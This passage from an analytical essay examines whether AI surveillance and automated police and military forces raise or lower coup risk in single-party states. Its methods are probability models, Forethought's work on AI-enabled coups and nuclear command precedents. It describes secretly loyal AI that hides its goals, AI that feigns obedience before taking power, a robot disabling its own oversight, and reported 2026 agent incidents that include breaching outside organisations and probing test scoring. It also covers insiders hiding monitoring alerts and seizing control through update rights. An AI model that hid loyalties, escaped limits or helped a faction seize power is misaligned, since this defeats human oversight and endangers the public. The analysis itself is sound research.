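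Repeated scans would give the ruler more false alarms. If the system runs every month and its errors are independent, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would flag about 11 per cent of innocent officials, or roughly 340 people, at least once in a year. In most months there would be no plot, so every alert would be false. Investigators who have cleared hundreds of colleagues may stop taking alerts seriously, or start treating some flagged colleagues as guilty to justify the system. Keeping a record of who has been cleared would reduce repeat investigations, but it could also protect an official who later became disloyal.

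The 90 per cent detection rate is also the least certain number in the illustration. To measure it, a regime would need to compare the records of many confirmed plotters with those of loyal officials. Most regimes have uncovered few plots, often decades ago, and some of the people they convicted may have been innocent. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can confirm the identity of someone already under suspicion, but consider it far less reliable at picking dangerous people out of millions when there is no particular suspect. Senior officials fall between these cases, because the state knows who they are and has long files on them but has to guess what they intend.

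### Plots the system could miss

People change their behaviour once they know what a system detects. Anastasopoulos and Lian mention using coded language, leaving phones at home and going back to talking in person, all of which make a model trained on earlier behaviour less accurate. Officials are less free to do this than ordinary citizens. If a minister starts leaving his phone at home every Thursday, the change may itself trigger an alert, and his driver still knows where he went.

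Plotters who talk face to face leave no record of what they said, but there is usually a record that they met. That record helps the ruler only if the meeting is unusual, and the officials best placed to remove a ruler often have the best reasons to meet. A defence minister has to see the commander of the capital's garrison, and the head of the ruler's guard has to discuss routes and rosters with the police. Moving troops can also look like an exercise, and counting votes before a central committee meeting can look like ordinary party business. A system that searches for odd patterns would therefore be better at finding an isolated colonel who is recruiting strangers than a few colleagues who already work together.

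The ruler could forbid some of these contacts, as rulers did before AI by keeping commanders apart. But the government needs many of them to function, and an army whose generals cannot plan together will fight badly. He could also place microphones in every official meeting and have software analyse the conversations. Plotters would then have to rely on hints and on trust built up over years. That would limit their numbers, but people who have served together since they were cadets might still be able to organise a plot. Officials who run the system could also alter what it reports, and better detection software would not prevent that.

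Some coups may need very little plotting, because a public event can change which side officers expect to win. If the ruler collapses during a televised speech or loses a war, hundreds of officials will start wondering on the same evening whether their colleagues still support him. The monitoring system may find no earlier meetings or payments. It could still report who telephoned whom that night, but the ruler would need people or machines that would act on the report within hours.

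## How automated force could let a few people take over

A machine that could arrest plotters within hours of an alert could arrest the politburo just as quickly if someone else gained control of it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could concentrate power by replacing the people a ruler depends on, including soldiers, civil servants and the wider workforce. If AI could do all their jobs, the ruler would no longer need these people's consent, and neither would anyone who took the machines from him.

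### Why the number of cooperators matters

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the AI systems that companies use internally, argues that a small group could use highly advanced AI to stage a coup, which traditionally involves many conspirators. Its hypothetical example is a company executive working with a few trusted researchers.

Suppose a seizure of power needs the cooperation of a certain number of people, each with an independent 3 per cent chance of refusing or reporting it, and any one of them can stop it by doing so. With these invented numbers, a seizure that needs 100 people has about a 5 per cent chance of going ahead, while one that needs five has about an 86 per cent chance. The real gap is probably smaller because people's decisions are not independent. Officers become more likely to join when they see others joining, so plotters who seem to be winning can recruit 100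 people more easily than this calculation implies. Still, plotters who control machines don't have to seem likely to win before they can use them, as they would if they relied on people.

A small automated force could decide what a much larger human army does. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening. Human officers would also watch what the machines did. The officer in the earlier example joined a coup once he thought its chance of success was above 75 per cent. If he saw automated units around the capital following the plotters' orders, and knew that no appeal to loyalty could turn them back, his estimate might rise above that level at once. If the machines stayed with the ruler, his estimate would fall and the coup would probably collapse.

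People's economic leverage over their rulers could also weaken, though more slowly. Forethought compares revenue from taxing AI companies to revenue from natural resources, which tends to make governments less accountable because they depend less on taxpayers. Strikes would do little harm to such a government if AI could do the strikers' work. Losing this leverage would hardly affect the outcome of a coup, but it would affect whether the population could later force a small group to give power back.

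### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

One of the three risk factors Forethought identifies is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to an institution's leader, meaning that it puts his instructions before the law or the institution's own rules. Forethought expects scrutiny to push institutions towards systems that obey the law. But a leader has the authority to insist on obedience, and a crisis gives him a reason to hurry. In one scenario, a military buys robots that follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first when they conflict. The robots then carry out some of his illegal orders. A human officer who was unsure which to follow might stall or call a colleague.

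An AI system could also be secretly loyal to someone other than the ruler. Forethought thinks the greatest risk comes from the leaders of AI projects, though officials or foreign adversaries might also be responsible. The idea has some experimental support, because researchers have built demonstration models that hide a goal until they can act on it. These demonstrations don't show that anyone has put a secret loyalty into a working weapon, but they do suggest that a ruler can't infer much from years of good behaviour, since a secretly loyal system would behave well until its beneficiary needed it. Testing would help least where the developer understands the system far better than the inspectors do.

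The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people have AI capabilities that nobody else can match. Forethought is most concerned about weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. High development costs already limit the number of leading AI projects, and a government could narrow access further by merging them into one. Exclusive access could matter even if the state had no automated forces. In one scenario, most officers consult the same AI adviser, and a small group gains control of it and uses it to tell them all that a coup already has broad support. This advice would work much like the broadcast in Singh's account of coups, provided the officers knew their colleagues used the same adviser.

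The risk factors can reinforce one another. For example, a head of state with exclusive access to expert AI advice could find out whether the army's AI systems would really follow him. But all the risk factors depend on AI that outperforms top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that such AI was far beyond the systems of the time. The risks from open and secret loyalties also arise only if the state has put such AI into its army or government.

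### What the ruler wants and what the party wants

Forethought thinks its account of the risk applies to any political system, although its scenarios mostly involve presidents, legislatures and courts. In a single-party state, no independent court or opposition party can object when the ruler demands that the machines obey him personally. Only his colleagues in the party leadership could refuse, and monitoring may already have made them afraid to act together. He would therefore gain personal control of the machines more easily than an elected president would.

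According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the threat to an automated military could come from a country's enemies, from people at the companies that build it, or from those already in political power. A ruling party would have to guard against all of them, including its own leader, who may be able to take control simply by demanding it. The leader would have to guard against foreign states, the suppliers and his own security chiefs.

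Automated forces protect a ruler only while he controls the software credentials they obey, such as a key or a list of authorised people. Anyone who gained control of those credentials would get the same obedience. A human bodyguard knows the ruler by sight and might question an order to lock him in his residence, but a machine has no personal attachment to him that could make it hesitate. Complete obedience therefore makes the ruler safer from his subordinates, but it also means he could lose all his protection at once.

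The ruler and the party would also disagree about whom the machines should obey when he leaves office. If they obey him personally, nobody can lawfully command them when he dies or falls into a coma, and the people around him have a strong reason to hide his condition and keep issuing orders in his name. If they obey whoever holds his office, a party vote could transfer control to a successor. The Soviet Central Committee could vote Khrushchev out in 1964 because the people with guns accepted the result. A similar vote would have no effect on machines that still obeyed the man it had removed. A ruler who feared his colleagues would therefore want the machines to obey him personally, while his colleagues would want them to obey whoever held the office.

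### Which remedies could a ruling party adopt?

Forethought recommends setting rules on what AI systems may do, enforcing them with technical measures, and sharing information and control more widely, so that several institutions could stop a takeover. It wrote these remedies for democracies but believes many of the principles apply more broadly. The table lists some of the remedies, the nearest version of each that a ruling party might adopt, and the main obstacle. The last two columns are inferences from how single-party regimes work.

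| Remedy for a democracy | Nearest single-party version | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent AI projects behind the military's systems | Separate suppliers for the army, the police and the ruler's guard | All suppliers answer to the same party |
| Several officials approve major orders, and a court may veto them | Several politburo members approve them | The ruler loses sole control |
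| Government AI does not serve partisan interests | AI does not serve one leader or faction against party bodies | The ruler decides what counts as a faction |
| Outside experts check for secret loyalties | A party discipline body checks for them | The inspectors may report only to the ruler |
| Autonomous weapons never fire on citizens | Probably none | The regime may want the weapons for internal control |
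| Legislators, rival parties and journalists can see how the state uses AI | Politburo members can see it | The regime allows no rival parties or free press |

A ruler would probably accept using several suppliers more readily than any other remedy, because this resembles the parallel forces that autocrats already keep. Forethought warns that separate manufacturers offer little protection if they all build on AI from the same project. There is also pressure to connect separate systems. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, reports that Chinese cities and provinces bought technology from different firms and that their systems cannot always work together, which is inefficient but makes it harder for one group to control them all. But China has spent the past fifteen years connecting them. Two regional systems now let the party monitor more than 20 per cent of the population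 through a pair of screens, and Weber expects a national command centre soon.

A rule against partisan use makes little sense where the party and the state are hardly separate. The weaker version in the table would protect party bodies from a single leader, so he would resist it. Training AI to follow the law has a similar problem, since the party can change the law. Party statutes might be more useful, because they usually state which body elects the leader, and AI that followed them would recognise that body's valid vote against the leader. Someone would still have to interpret the statutes in a dispute. Forethought points out that if AI systems deferred completely to a committee of interpreters, the committee could stage a coup itself.

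According to Forethought, even powerful leaders have an interest in these protections as long as nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. That could be true of a politburo that has not yet decided who will run the machines. Boix and Svolik argue that a ruler keeps power-sharing bargains only while his allies could credibly rebel. This suggests that the allies would have only a brief opportunity to secure the protections, before machines replaced the human forces that a rebellion depends on. A ruler might prefer the simpler remedy of putting trusted relatives or followers in charge of the AI systems. That would keep outsiders away from the controls, but it would recreate the praetorian risk with more powerful guards.

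Safeguards may still be worthwhile even if a determined leader could remove them. Forethought argues that many people would try to seize power only if they happened to be in a position to do it. This seems plausible for a security chief, who may not plan to replace the ruler until he discovers that he could.

### Could a small group succeed?

No small group would control every force if the army, the police and the ruler's guard kept separate systems. Weber cites the political scientist Minxin Pei, who argues that China's leaders maintain several rival security agencies partly to keep the apparatus in check. Automation might strengthen this defence. Human soldiers in a parallel force may join whichever side looks likely to win, whereas an automated force under separate control would keep resisting as instructed. But the software has to be separate too. If one AI project designed most of the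 systems, they might share weaknesses, and Forethought thinks a few of these could be enough to compromise most of the force. Separate systems are probably the best protection against a takeover by a few people, but an outsider would struggle to verify that they were separate.

It is also doubtful that a handful of people could stay in power. Machines need electricity and repairs, and a new government usually wants foreign recognition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that concentrated power alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that one must also show why the mechanisms that could correct it would fail. Power workers could strike, for instance, and technicians could refuse to service the robots. These are good reasons to doubt that five people could rule for decades, but weaker reasons to doubt that they could seize power, which might take only a day or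 two. After that, they could pay or frighten people into cooperating, as new rulers have often done. A faction that captured the state might not need new recognition, because foreign governments would still be dealing with the same ruler.

Human workers would become unnecessary only if robots could also do the maintenance. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1. It adds that building robots that can match people at all tasks would take significant technical progress.

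Plotters would also have to trust the AI with their lives. They could not rehearse the coup, and the system might refuse, break down or report them. Forethought recommends that AI systems alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. In a single-party state, the alert would presumably go to the ruler or the security service, so it would be useless if the security chief who receives it is the one plotting.

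The plotters would also have to trust one another. A leader with sole control of the machines no longer needs his accomplices, and Forethought warns that he could replace even his closest allies with AI. Five plotters who foresaw this might never agree on who should hold the controls. Like members of a ruling coalition, they could not force the leader to keep his promises. This distrust makes small conspiracies less stable than their size suggests, but it does not stop one person who already has sole control.

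### When the AI obeys neither side

Both arguments about AI assume that the machines do what their controllers tell them. Forethought considers a coup staged with systems that only appear to obey, which might succeed until the systems took power themselves. Weber lists rogue AI among the Chinese Communist Party's vulnerabilities and asks whether a patrol robot might disable its own oversight if an officer's instructions made the robot less efficient. The robot example is speculative, but AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, exceeded their authorisation several times in 2026.

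In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nearly 700 agents coordinated the attack, according to a report covered in Agence France-Presse's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, OpenAI shelved the planned release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

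None of these agents controlled weapons. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the July attack and concluded that it seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scoring worked. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about whether AI would try to take political power, but much better evidence that specialist companies cannot always keep capable agents within set limits. A security ministry would probably find it no easier to control them.

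Unreliable AI is a problem for both the ruler and the plotters, but perhaps more for the ruler. He needs the machines to work every day for years without harming loyal officials or ignoring a genuine order, while plotters might need them to work only once. But he can test them openly and correct faults, and the plotters may not get a second attempt. Weber describes a related dilemma for the Chinese leadership, which can either entrust its security to systems that no one may fully understand, or keep relying on people whose mistakes could also bring down the regime.

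### What police machines do in late 2026

China has probably gone further than any other single-party state in automating its policing. Weber writes that the party thinks its surveillance system depends too much on people and wants one that needs little human participation, with AI acting through drones, autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. China already has about 700 million surveillance cameras, and AI can search their footage and suggest where to send patrols. In March 2025, Lenovo introduced a city-management system that can carry out decisions as well as recommend them. The first two cities to use it were Yichang and Wuyishan, where people still set the goals and approve crucial decisions.

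But these systems mostly act by denying people services. They could invalidate a train ticket or stop a connected car from starting, but a person still has to make an arrest. Pei, whom Weber quotes, says that the party's surveillance could not function without its network of millions of informers and spies. The police allow robots to identify suspicious behaviour but not to arrest anyone, and their maxim is "digital assistants, not digital deciders". Weber expects robots to start arresting dissidents, though reports from 2026 do not yet show this happening.

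The traffic robots in Hangzhou have no guns and no power of arrest. AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026) says that they warn cyclists without helmets and direct traffic without remote control, while police monitor and dispatch them through a central platform. Their maker says there are nearly 50 in about eight cities and expects almost 200 by the end of the year. In a Shanghai pilot, drones detect street traders' violations and a humanoid robot explains the rules, but human officers assess the situation and enforce the law, according to Global Times' *Shanghai launches first human-robot collaborative urban management enforcement pilot program* (2026). The Bantian area has opened a robot police station with humanoids, robot dogs and patrol vehicles, and the authorities there describe the robots as assistants to human officers, according to NDTV Profit's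 *Robots Join China's Police Force As Autonomous Machines Take On Street Patrols* (2026).

The police in Wuxi plan to go somewhat further with a robot squad they developed with eight local companies, according to *AI-empowered safety* (2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review. The robots are meant to patrol residential areas on their own and report incidents to a command centre, while officers wearing augmented-reality glasses see what the robots see and direct operations remotely. This would reduce the number of officers on the street, but an officer would still decide how to respond to an incident. State media and manufacturers have good reasons to exaggerate what such machines can do, so the robots' powers are probably no greater than the limited ones the article describes.

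The closest thing to automated force is Fuxi, a humanoid robot made by the state arms company NORINCO. Minfin's *Китай випробовує гуманоїдних роботів для патрулювання та протидії масовим заворушенням* (2026), relaying a report by the Japanese agency Kyodo, says that the company showed it in Beijing in August 2026 with a shield and a police baton. The robot can push people back with the shield, and its developers trained it on data about the movements of armed police. An operator can control it remotely in real time. It is still being tested, and nothing in the public demonstrations indicates that it can use force without a human decision. When the robot is operated remotely, the operator can still refuse an order, as any police officer can, although he no longer has to face the crowd.

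None of these machines would let five people seize a capital. That would take robots that can enter a defended building, overcome armed resistance and hold the building without human help. The Chinese military is exploring humanoids for patrols, logistics and urban operations, according to a Reuters report cited by NDTV Profit, but that is far from fielding such a force. Software has advanced faster. Agents that can break into real companies already have some of the hacking ability that Forethought described in 2025 as a future risk, so exclusive access to such agents may become dangerous well before robot soldiers do.

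The strong form of the concentration argument therefore still depends on future machines, but a government could change the machines' legal powers much faster than engineers could improve their abilities. An assessor should watch for rules that let robots detain people or use force without an officer's decision, and for automated units in the forces that guard the leadership. Automation among the guards matters most, because a few dozen machines at the leaders' compound could be more dangerous to the ruler than thousands directing traffic.

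## Putting both arguments into one calculation

The earlier examples changed either the risk of exposure per person or the number of people a plot needs, but a simple model can change both at once. Its inputs are invented for illustration, so its results are not estimates for any real country.

### The chance that a plot stays secret

Suppose a plot needs *n* people, and the security services detect each of them with probability *d* before the plotters act. If the detections are independent, and one is enough to expose everyone, the plot stays secret with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ.

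Suppose that before AI, *n* is 50 and *d* is 5 per cent. The plot then has a 7.7 per cent chance of staying secret. If AI monitoring raises *d* to 20 per cent, the chance falls to about one in 70,000. But if automation also cuts *n* to three, the chance rises to 51 per cent. To bring it back down to 7.7 per cent, *d* would have to be about 57.5 per cent.

The table gives the chance of secrecy for other combinations.

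| People needed | *d* = 5% | *d* = 20% | *d* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.001% | practically 0 |
| 12 | 54% | 6.9% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 77% | 33% | 3% |
| 3 | 86% | 51% | 12.5% |

Automation can outweigh monitoring even if the minimum group stays larger than three. With *d* at 20 per cent, a plot of 11 people is slightly more likely to stay secret than the old plot of 50 was at 5 per cent, while a plot of 12 is slightly less likely to.

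The smaller numbers apply only to people who can direct the machines. A general without access to them would still need his 50 colleagues, and might have to fight the machines as well. At today's level of automation, even someone who can direct the machines would need most of the 50. On secrecy alone, the monitoring argument is therefore stronger for now, at least for plotters who don't run the monitoring system.

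### When a plotter runs the monitoring system

If one of the three plotters runs the system and it cannot catch him, only the other two risk detection. With *d* at 20 per cent, the plot stays secret 64 per cent of the time. To cut that to 7.7 per cent, the services would need a 72 per cent chance of detecting each of the other two. A controller who could act alone would not need to recruit anyone, so the system would have nothing to detect.

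A security chief might also be able to hide alerts about his allies. Suppose he joins a plot of 50 and suppresses everything the AI system finds about its members, so that only the old informers could expose them. Then *d* returns to 5 per cent and the chance that the plot stays secret returns to 7.7 per cent, over 5,000 times what it was with the system working. This doesn't require robot soldiers, so it could happen with today's tools.

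Evidence from other guarded sites suggests that guards deserve at least as much suspicion as everyone else. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards carried out 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. But stealing goods is much easier than taking over a state, and the figure means little unless we know what share of the staff were guards. Machiavelli gives a political example in his chapter *Of Conspiracies*, where three people, two of them captains of the guard, killed the Roman emperor Commodus the same night they found their names on a list of people he meant to kill.

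### Where realistic inputs might come from

The formula resembles one in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), which estimates how long large conspiracies could last. The paper uses three exposed American scandals, including the National Security Agency's mass surveillance, to estimate the chance that one person would reveal a secret in a year. Its estimates range from about 4 to 245 in a million. Even at the highest rate, a group of 50 would have about a 1 per cent chance of exposure in a year, compared with 92 per cent for the plot of 50 before AI.

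These rates are a poor guide to coups. Grimes counted only leaks from within and left out detection by others, which is most of what a secret police force does. He also assumed that the agency's whole staff of 30,000 knew the secret. The philosopher Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that only people who knew the secret should count, and that the sample leaves out secrets nobody has exposed. Counting too many people makes the rate per person too low, while using only exposed secrets makes it too high, so it isn't clear which way the estimates are wrong. Hagen's point about who knows also applies to *n*, because a driver who believes he is taking part in an exercise may be essential to a coup but unable to reveal it.

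Records of coups may offer a better starting point. *African military coups d'état, 1956–2001* (2003) lists 80 successful coups, 108 failed attempts and 139 reported plots in 48 countries south of the Sahara. If these were all the plots, 57 per cent stayed secret until an attempt. For a group of 50, that implies a *d* of about 1.1 per cent. If monitoring made detection four times as likely, a plot of 50 would still have an 11 per cent chance of staying secret. However, counts of reported plots are unreliable, and the list covers many kinds of regime. Still, the records suggest that 5 per cent may be too high for *d* before AI, and too high a value would make the monitoring argument look stronger than it is.

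### How long the secret has to last

A single value of *d* also hides the effect of time. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, treats exposure as a risk that each participant runs in every unit of time. Suppose that risk is 1 per cent a month. Fifty people who plot for six months have about a 5 per cent chance of staying secret, whereas three people who plot for one month have a 97 per cent chance. A small group has fewer people to recruit and coordinate, so it may need less time as well. (A plot that recruits gradually runs less risk in its early months. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, gives the equation for a changing number of people, which his original article had wrong.)

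Hagen points out that a conspiracy needs secrecy only until it has achieved its aim. A coup may need it only until the morning when troops take up their positions. Quiet capture can require secrecy for much longer, because the faction has to deceive the ruler for as long as he could still dismiss or arrest its members. If each person had a 1 per cent chance of exposing the secret each month, three people would have about a 16 per cent chance of keeping it for five years. Controllers whose own system can't catch them would do much better, but a jealous colleague or a talkative relative could still expose them.

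### When detections are not independent

A single event, such as a message that names every member, can expose a whole group. Let *c* be the chance of such an event. The probability of secrecy becomes (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*)ⁿ, which cannot exceed 1 − *c*, however few people the plot needs. If *c* is 20 per cent, the three-person plot's chance of staying secret falls from 51 to 41 per cent. An informer inside the group has the same effect, and a servant might too. Machiavelli tells how a conspirator against Nero ordered his freedman to sharpen a dagger and prepare bandages. The freedman guessed why and reported him, and the arrests that followed ruined everyone involved.

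Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that the system misses the whole group of plotters. Otherwise it has a 22 per cent chance of detecting each member, which keeps the average at 20 per cent. The plot of 50 then has a 10 per cent chance of staying secret, instead of 0.001 per cent, while the three-person plot's chance hardly changes, at 52 per cent. The very low chance for large plots therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that members are detected independently. Human informers presumably miss whole groups too, so the starting figure of 7.7 per cent would be too low.

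Machiavelli's examples are hard to fit to a single value of *d*. He thought a secret was bound to come out once more than three or four people knew it. For four people to have an even chance of keeping a secret, *d* would have to be about 16 per cent, and at that rate a group of 50 would keep one about once in 6,000 tries. Yet he also describes the Pazzi plot against the Medici family in Florence, which stayed secret until the plotters struck, even though more than 50 people knew about it. He considered this almost miraculous. A simpler explanation is that some groups are much harder to detect than others, a difference that is lost in an average over all plots.

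### From secrecy to total risk

For a coup to topple the ruler, a group must attempt it, keep it secret, and then succeed. When the probabilities are small, his yearly risk is roughly *g* × *m* × *s* × *w*, where *g* is the number of groups that could act, *m* is the chance that a given group tries in a year, *s* is the chance that its plot stays secret, and *w* is the chance that a secret plot succeeds.

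Suppose that before AI, 40 senior people could each lead a group, and each had a 1 per cent chance of trying in any year. If each plot had a 7.7 per cent chance of staying secret, and half of those that did succeeded, the ruler's risk would be about 1.5 per cent a year. This matches the rough rate for dominant-party regimes given earlier, but many other combinations of inputs would match it equally well.

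| Who might act | *g* | *m* | *s* | *w* | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary elite before AI | 40 | 1% | 7.7% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary elite under AI monitoring | 40 | 1% | 0.001% | 50% | practically 0 |
| Controllers of automated forces | 2 | 1% | 64% | 50% | 0.6% |
| The same controllers, expecting a purge | 2 | 5% | 64% | 50% | 3.2% |

In the third row, the ruler is safer than he was before AI, even though a controllers' plot is eight times as likely to stay secret as an ordinary plot was then. The number of possible leaders has fallen from forty to two, which more than offsets the better secrecy. In the last row, fear makes the same two groups five times as likely to act, and the ruler's risk is about twice what it was before AI. The difference grows over a long reign. The political scientist Scott Sagan makes the same point about insider threats, which are unlikely on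 any given day but likely over time (Stanford News, *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*, 2017). If the yearly risks stay constant, the chance of losing power within ten years is about 6 per cent in the third row and 28 per cent in the last, compared with 14 per cent before AI.

The comparison makes AI look slightly worse than it should, because the 1.5 per cent covers only coups, while the controllers' risk includes capture. Security chiefs sometimes captured the state before AI too, so the true risk in the first row is higher by an unknown amount. The second row, however, assumes that detections are independent. If the system instead had a 10 per cent chance of missing a whole group, the risk from the ordinary elite would be about 2 per cent, higher than before AI, unless fear of the system also stopped people from trying.

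Reducing the number of controllers can also make it harder to require two people for each order. Sagan argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding security forces at nuclear sites can backfire, partly because each new guard might be a traitor. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replies that a larger force also makes it possible to have two people present wherever one could cause a catastrophe. Both points apply to controllers. If each independently has a 2 per cent chance of turning disloyal in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent with five controllers and 33 per cent with twenty. If an order needs two controllers, the chance that enough are disloyal to issue one falls to 0.4 per cent with five and 6 per cent with twenty. A ruler who wants few controllers should therefore also want a rule that none of them can act alone,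 provided that there are enough of them to staff it.

Bunn also shows how easily a model of this kind can mislead. In one of Sagan's examples, each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. When Bunn changed this to a 15 per cent reduction in whatever effectiveness remained, a force of six was no longer useless. He concludes that reasoning from first principles can't determine the right number of guards, and recommends collecting data from mock attacks.

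### What to estimate for a real regime

An assessor needs four estimates. The assessor has to work out the minimum group separately for controllers and for everyone else, by asking whose refusal would stop the seizure. This group will often differ between the army, the police and the ruler's guard.

For ordinary officials, the average chance of detection matters less than whether the system tends to miss whole groups. The chance of detecting controllers needs a separate estimate because it depends on who monitors them and whether they can alter what that person sees. Motive is the hardest to estimate because it can change within days if officials begin to expect a purge.

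These numbers don't have to be exact, because the assessor only needs to know which side of the break-even point the regime is on. In the example, if the controllers include the head of monitoring, the ruler is worse off than before AI once the yearly chance that some group of them tries to seize power exceeds about 5 per cent. If a separate agency had a 57.5 per cent chance of catching each of the three, that limit would rise to 40 per cent, but the ruler would then have to trust that agency.

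## Who can give orders to automated forces

The calculation above treats the controllers as a known group, but an assessor first has to identify them. An organisation chart is a poor guide, because an officer who commands a unit every day may depend on someone he has never met to keep his orders valid.

### What a machine checks

Before a robot unit obeys an order to close the road to the central committee building, command authentication has to establish three things. First, the order must come from the commander of the capital's garrison. He can prove this with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can verify. Second, the commander must have the authority to close this road, which the unit checks against a list of who may command what. Third, the order must be unaltered, meant for this unit, and not a copy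 of an earlier order.

A valid signature shows only that someone used the commander's key. It doesn't show that he was free, or even alive.

These checks don't cover the power to update the system or the power to disable it. An update can change the software, the list or the keys the system accepts, and someone who can add a key to the list doesn't need any of the existing keys. Someone who switches off the ruler's automated guards may decide a coup without giving them an order. The people who can update or disable the system may therefore matter more than the officer who gives the daily orders.

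*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a method for finding the smallest sets of parties that could cause an action by any route, including updates, recovery procedures and overrides. Wu and colleagues applied it to a model of a protocol from their own security company. The ordinary route needed the cooperation of five separately controlled parts, but a route that included replacing a certificate needed only three. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and the result concerns a model, not a working installation. But it shows why requiring five officials to approve an order shouldn't reassure a ruler. The method also counts parts under common control as one, so three officers with three keys add no protection if a single office can replace all three.

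The right to command need not pass down a chain automatically. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026) describes a design in which a robot with authority over a second robot does not automatically gain authority over a third that the second commands. A regime could apply the same rule to people, so that a security minister who commands the police chief could not directly command the police chief's machines.

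### Nuclear weapons as a precedent

Nuclear weapons are the best-documented example of a force that must obey only valid orders. According to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and never at any other time. These aims conflict because each check added to prevent unauthorised use could also obstruct an authorised order.

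The U.S. Air Force describes a permissive action link as a lock that prevents anyone from arming or firing a weapon without an authorised code, so a crew can have the weapon without being able to use it. The two-person rule requires at least two screened people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, gives the example of the Titan II missile, which would launch only if its crew turned two keys at once, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

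These measures restrain the ruler's subordinates but not the ruler. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, observes that practically every nuclear state seems to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to a single head of state. One argument against requiring a second person's consent is that an enemy could paralyse the system by eliminating that person. Some proposals therefore let one person decide alone in an emergency. For example, three American scientists suggested that the president should need the consent of the next two people in the line of succession, unless nobody could reach them in time.

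A rule that lets the last reachable leader give orders alone is riskier when the threat comes from insiders than when it comes from foreign enemies. A foreign enemy who wants to prevent retaliation gains little by killing two leaders if the third can still give the order. But an insider who would become the sole remaining authority has a reason to make his colleagues unreachable.

### The Soviet nuclear terminals in August 1991

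In August 1991, senior Soviet officials isolated President Gorbachev at his holiday residence in Foros, on the Black Sea, and tried to take power. Tsypkin (2004) translates testimony from the officers in charge of his link to the nuclear forces in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each had a terminal. Gorbachev's terminal travelled with him, and its operators took orders only from him. But the KGB, the secret police, controlled who entered and left the grounds.

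At 16:32 on 18 August, the operators lost all their links except a radio telephone to a nearby exchange, which stopped answering soon after 17:00. A general in the plot told the senior officer that this was how things should be and would last 24 hours. The next day, the General Staff ordered the officers back to Moscow with the terminal, whose memory was now blank. According to The Moscow Times, Gorbachev did not regain his link until he returned to Moscow early on 22 August.

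The plotters did not gain the control that Gorbachev had lost. Under the succession rules, their figurehead, Vice-President Yanaev, should have received a backup terminal. Only the military could activate it, and Tsypkin finds no evidence that they did. Several senior officers doubted that the coup would succeed and did not want to face Gorbachev's revenge. Operators in Moscow also deactivated the other two terminals. The defence minister was one of the plotters. Tsypkin writes that the chief of the General Staff also supported the coup, but the Los Angeles Times (1991) published a correction stating that nobody had established this.

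Accounts conflict on whether the nuclear forces could still launch a strike. The colonel in charge of Gorbachev's link testified that disconnecting his terminal disabled the whole command system. But the head of the Soviet military-industrial commission believed that the General Staff could have launched a retaliatory strike without Gorbachev. The two statements are compatible if the colonel meant the normal procedure and the commission head meant an emergency one. According to the National Security Archive (2021), US Senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about control of the weapons on 2 September and was not reassured.

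Tsypkin concludes that technical barriers made it practically impossible for one faction to seize Soviet nuclear weapons, and that the weakness was political. The KGB ran Gorbachev's communications, and when it cut them off during the 1991 coup, military officers were too used to fearing the KGB to resist. So a ruler can lose control of a force even if nobody steals his codes. Yeltsin later broke up the KGB. Putin reunited several of its parts, but kept the leaders' bodyguards and communications in a separate service that answered only to him.

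Activating Yanaev's terminal also depended on officers who could wait to see who was winning. An automated system would have accepted him as soon as someone with the power to update it registered him as president. The officers' hesitation therefore protected Gorbachev, which a strict succession rule would not have done.

### Where police and armies differ

Police machines would have to act many times a day, in particular streets and often within seconds, so a politburo couldn't approve each action. Commanders would probably set limits in advance and let the machines act within them. In a military example from *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a commander tells an unmanned vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to put concealment before speed. The vehicle chooses its own route but must contact the commander if a detour adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time.

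Several people can share the power to set limits on automated forces. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which certain uses of force need separate permission from each designated officer. A machine that is out of contact would lose its authority once it reached limits set in its mission plan. A regime could require joint approval only for rare decisions, such as sending armed machines into the leadership compound or changing the list of commanders, and leave traffic and patrols to local officers.

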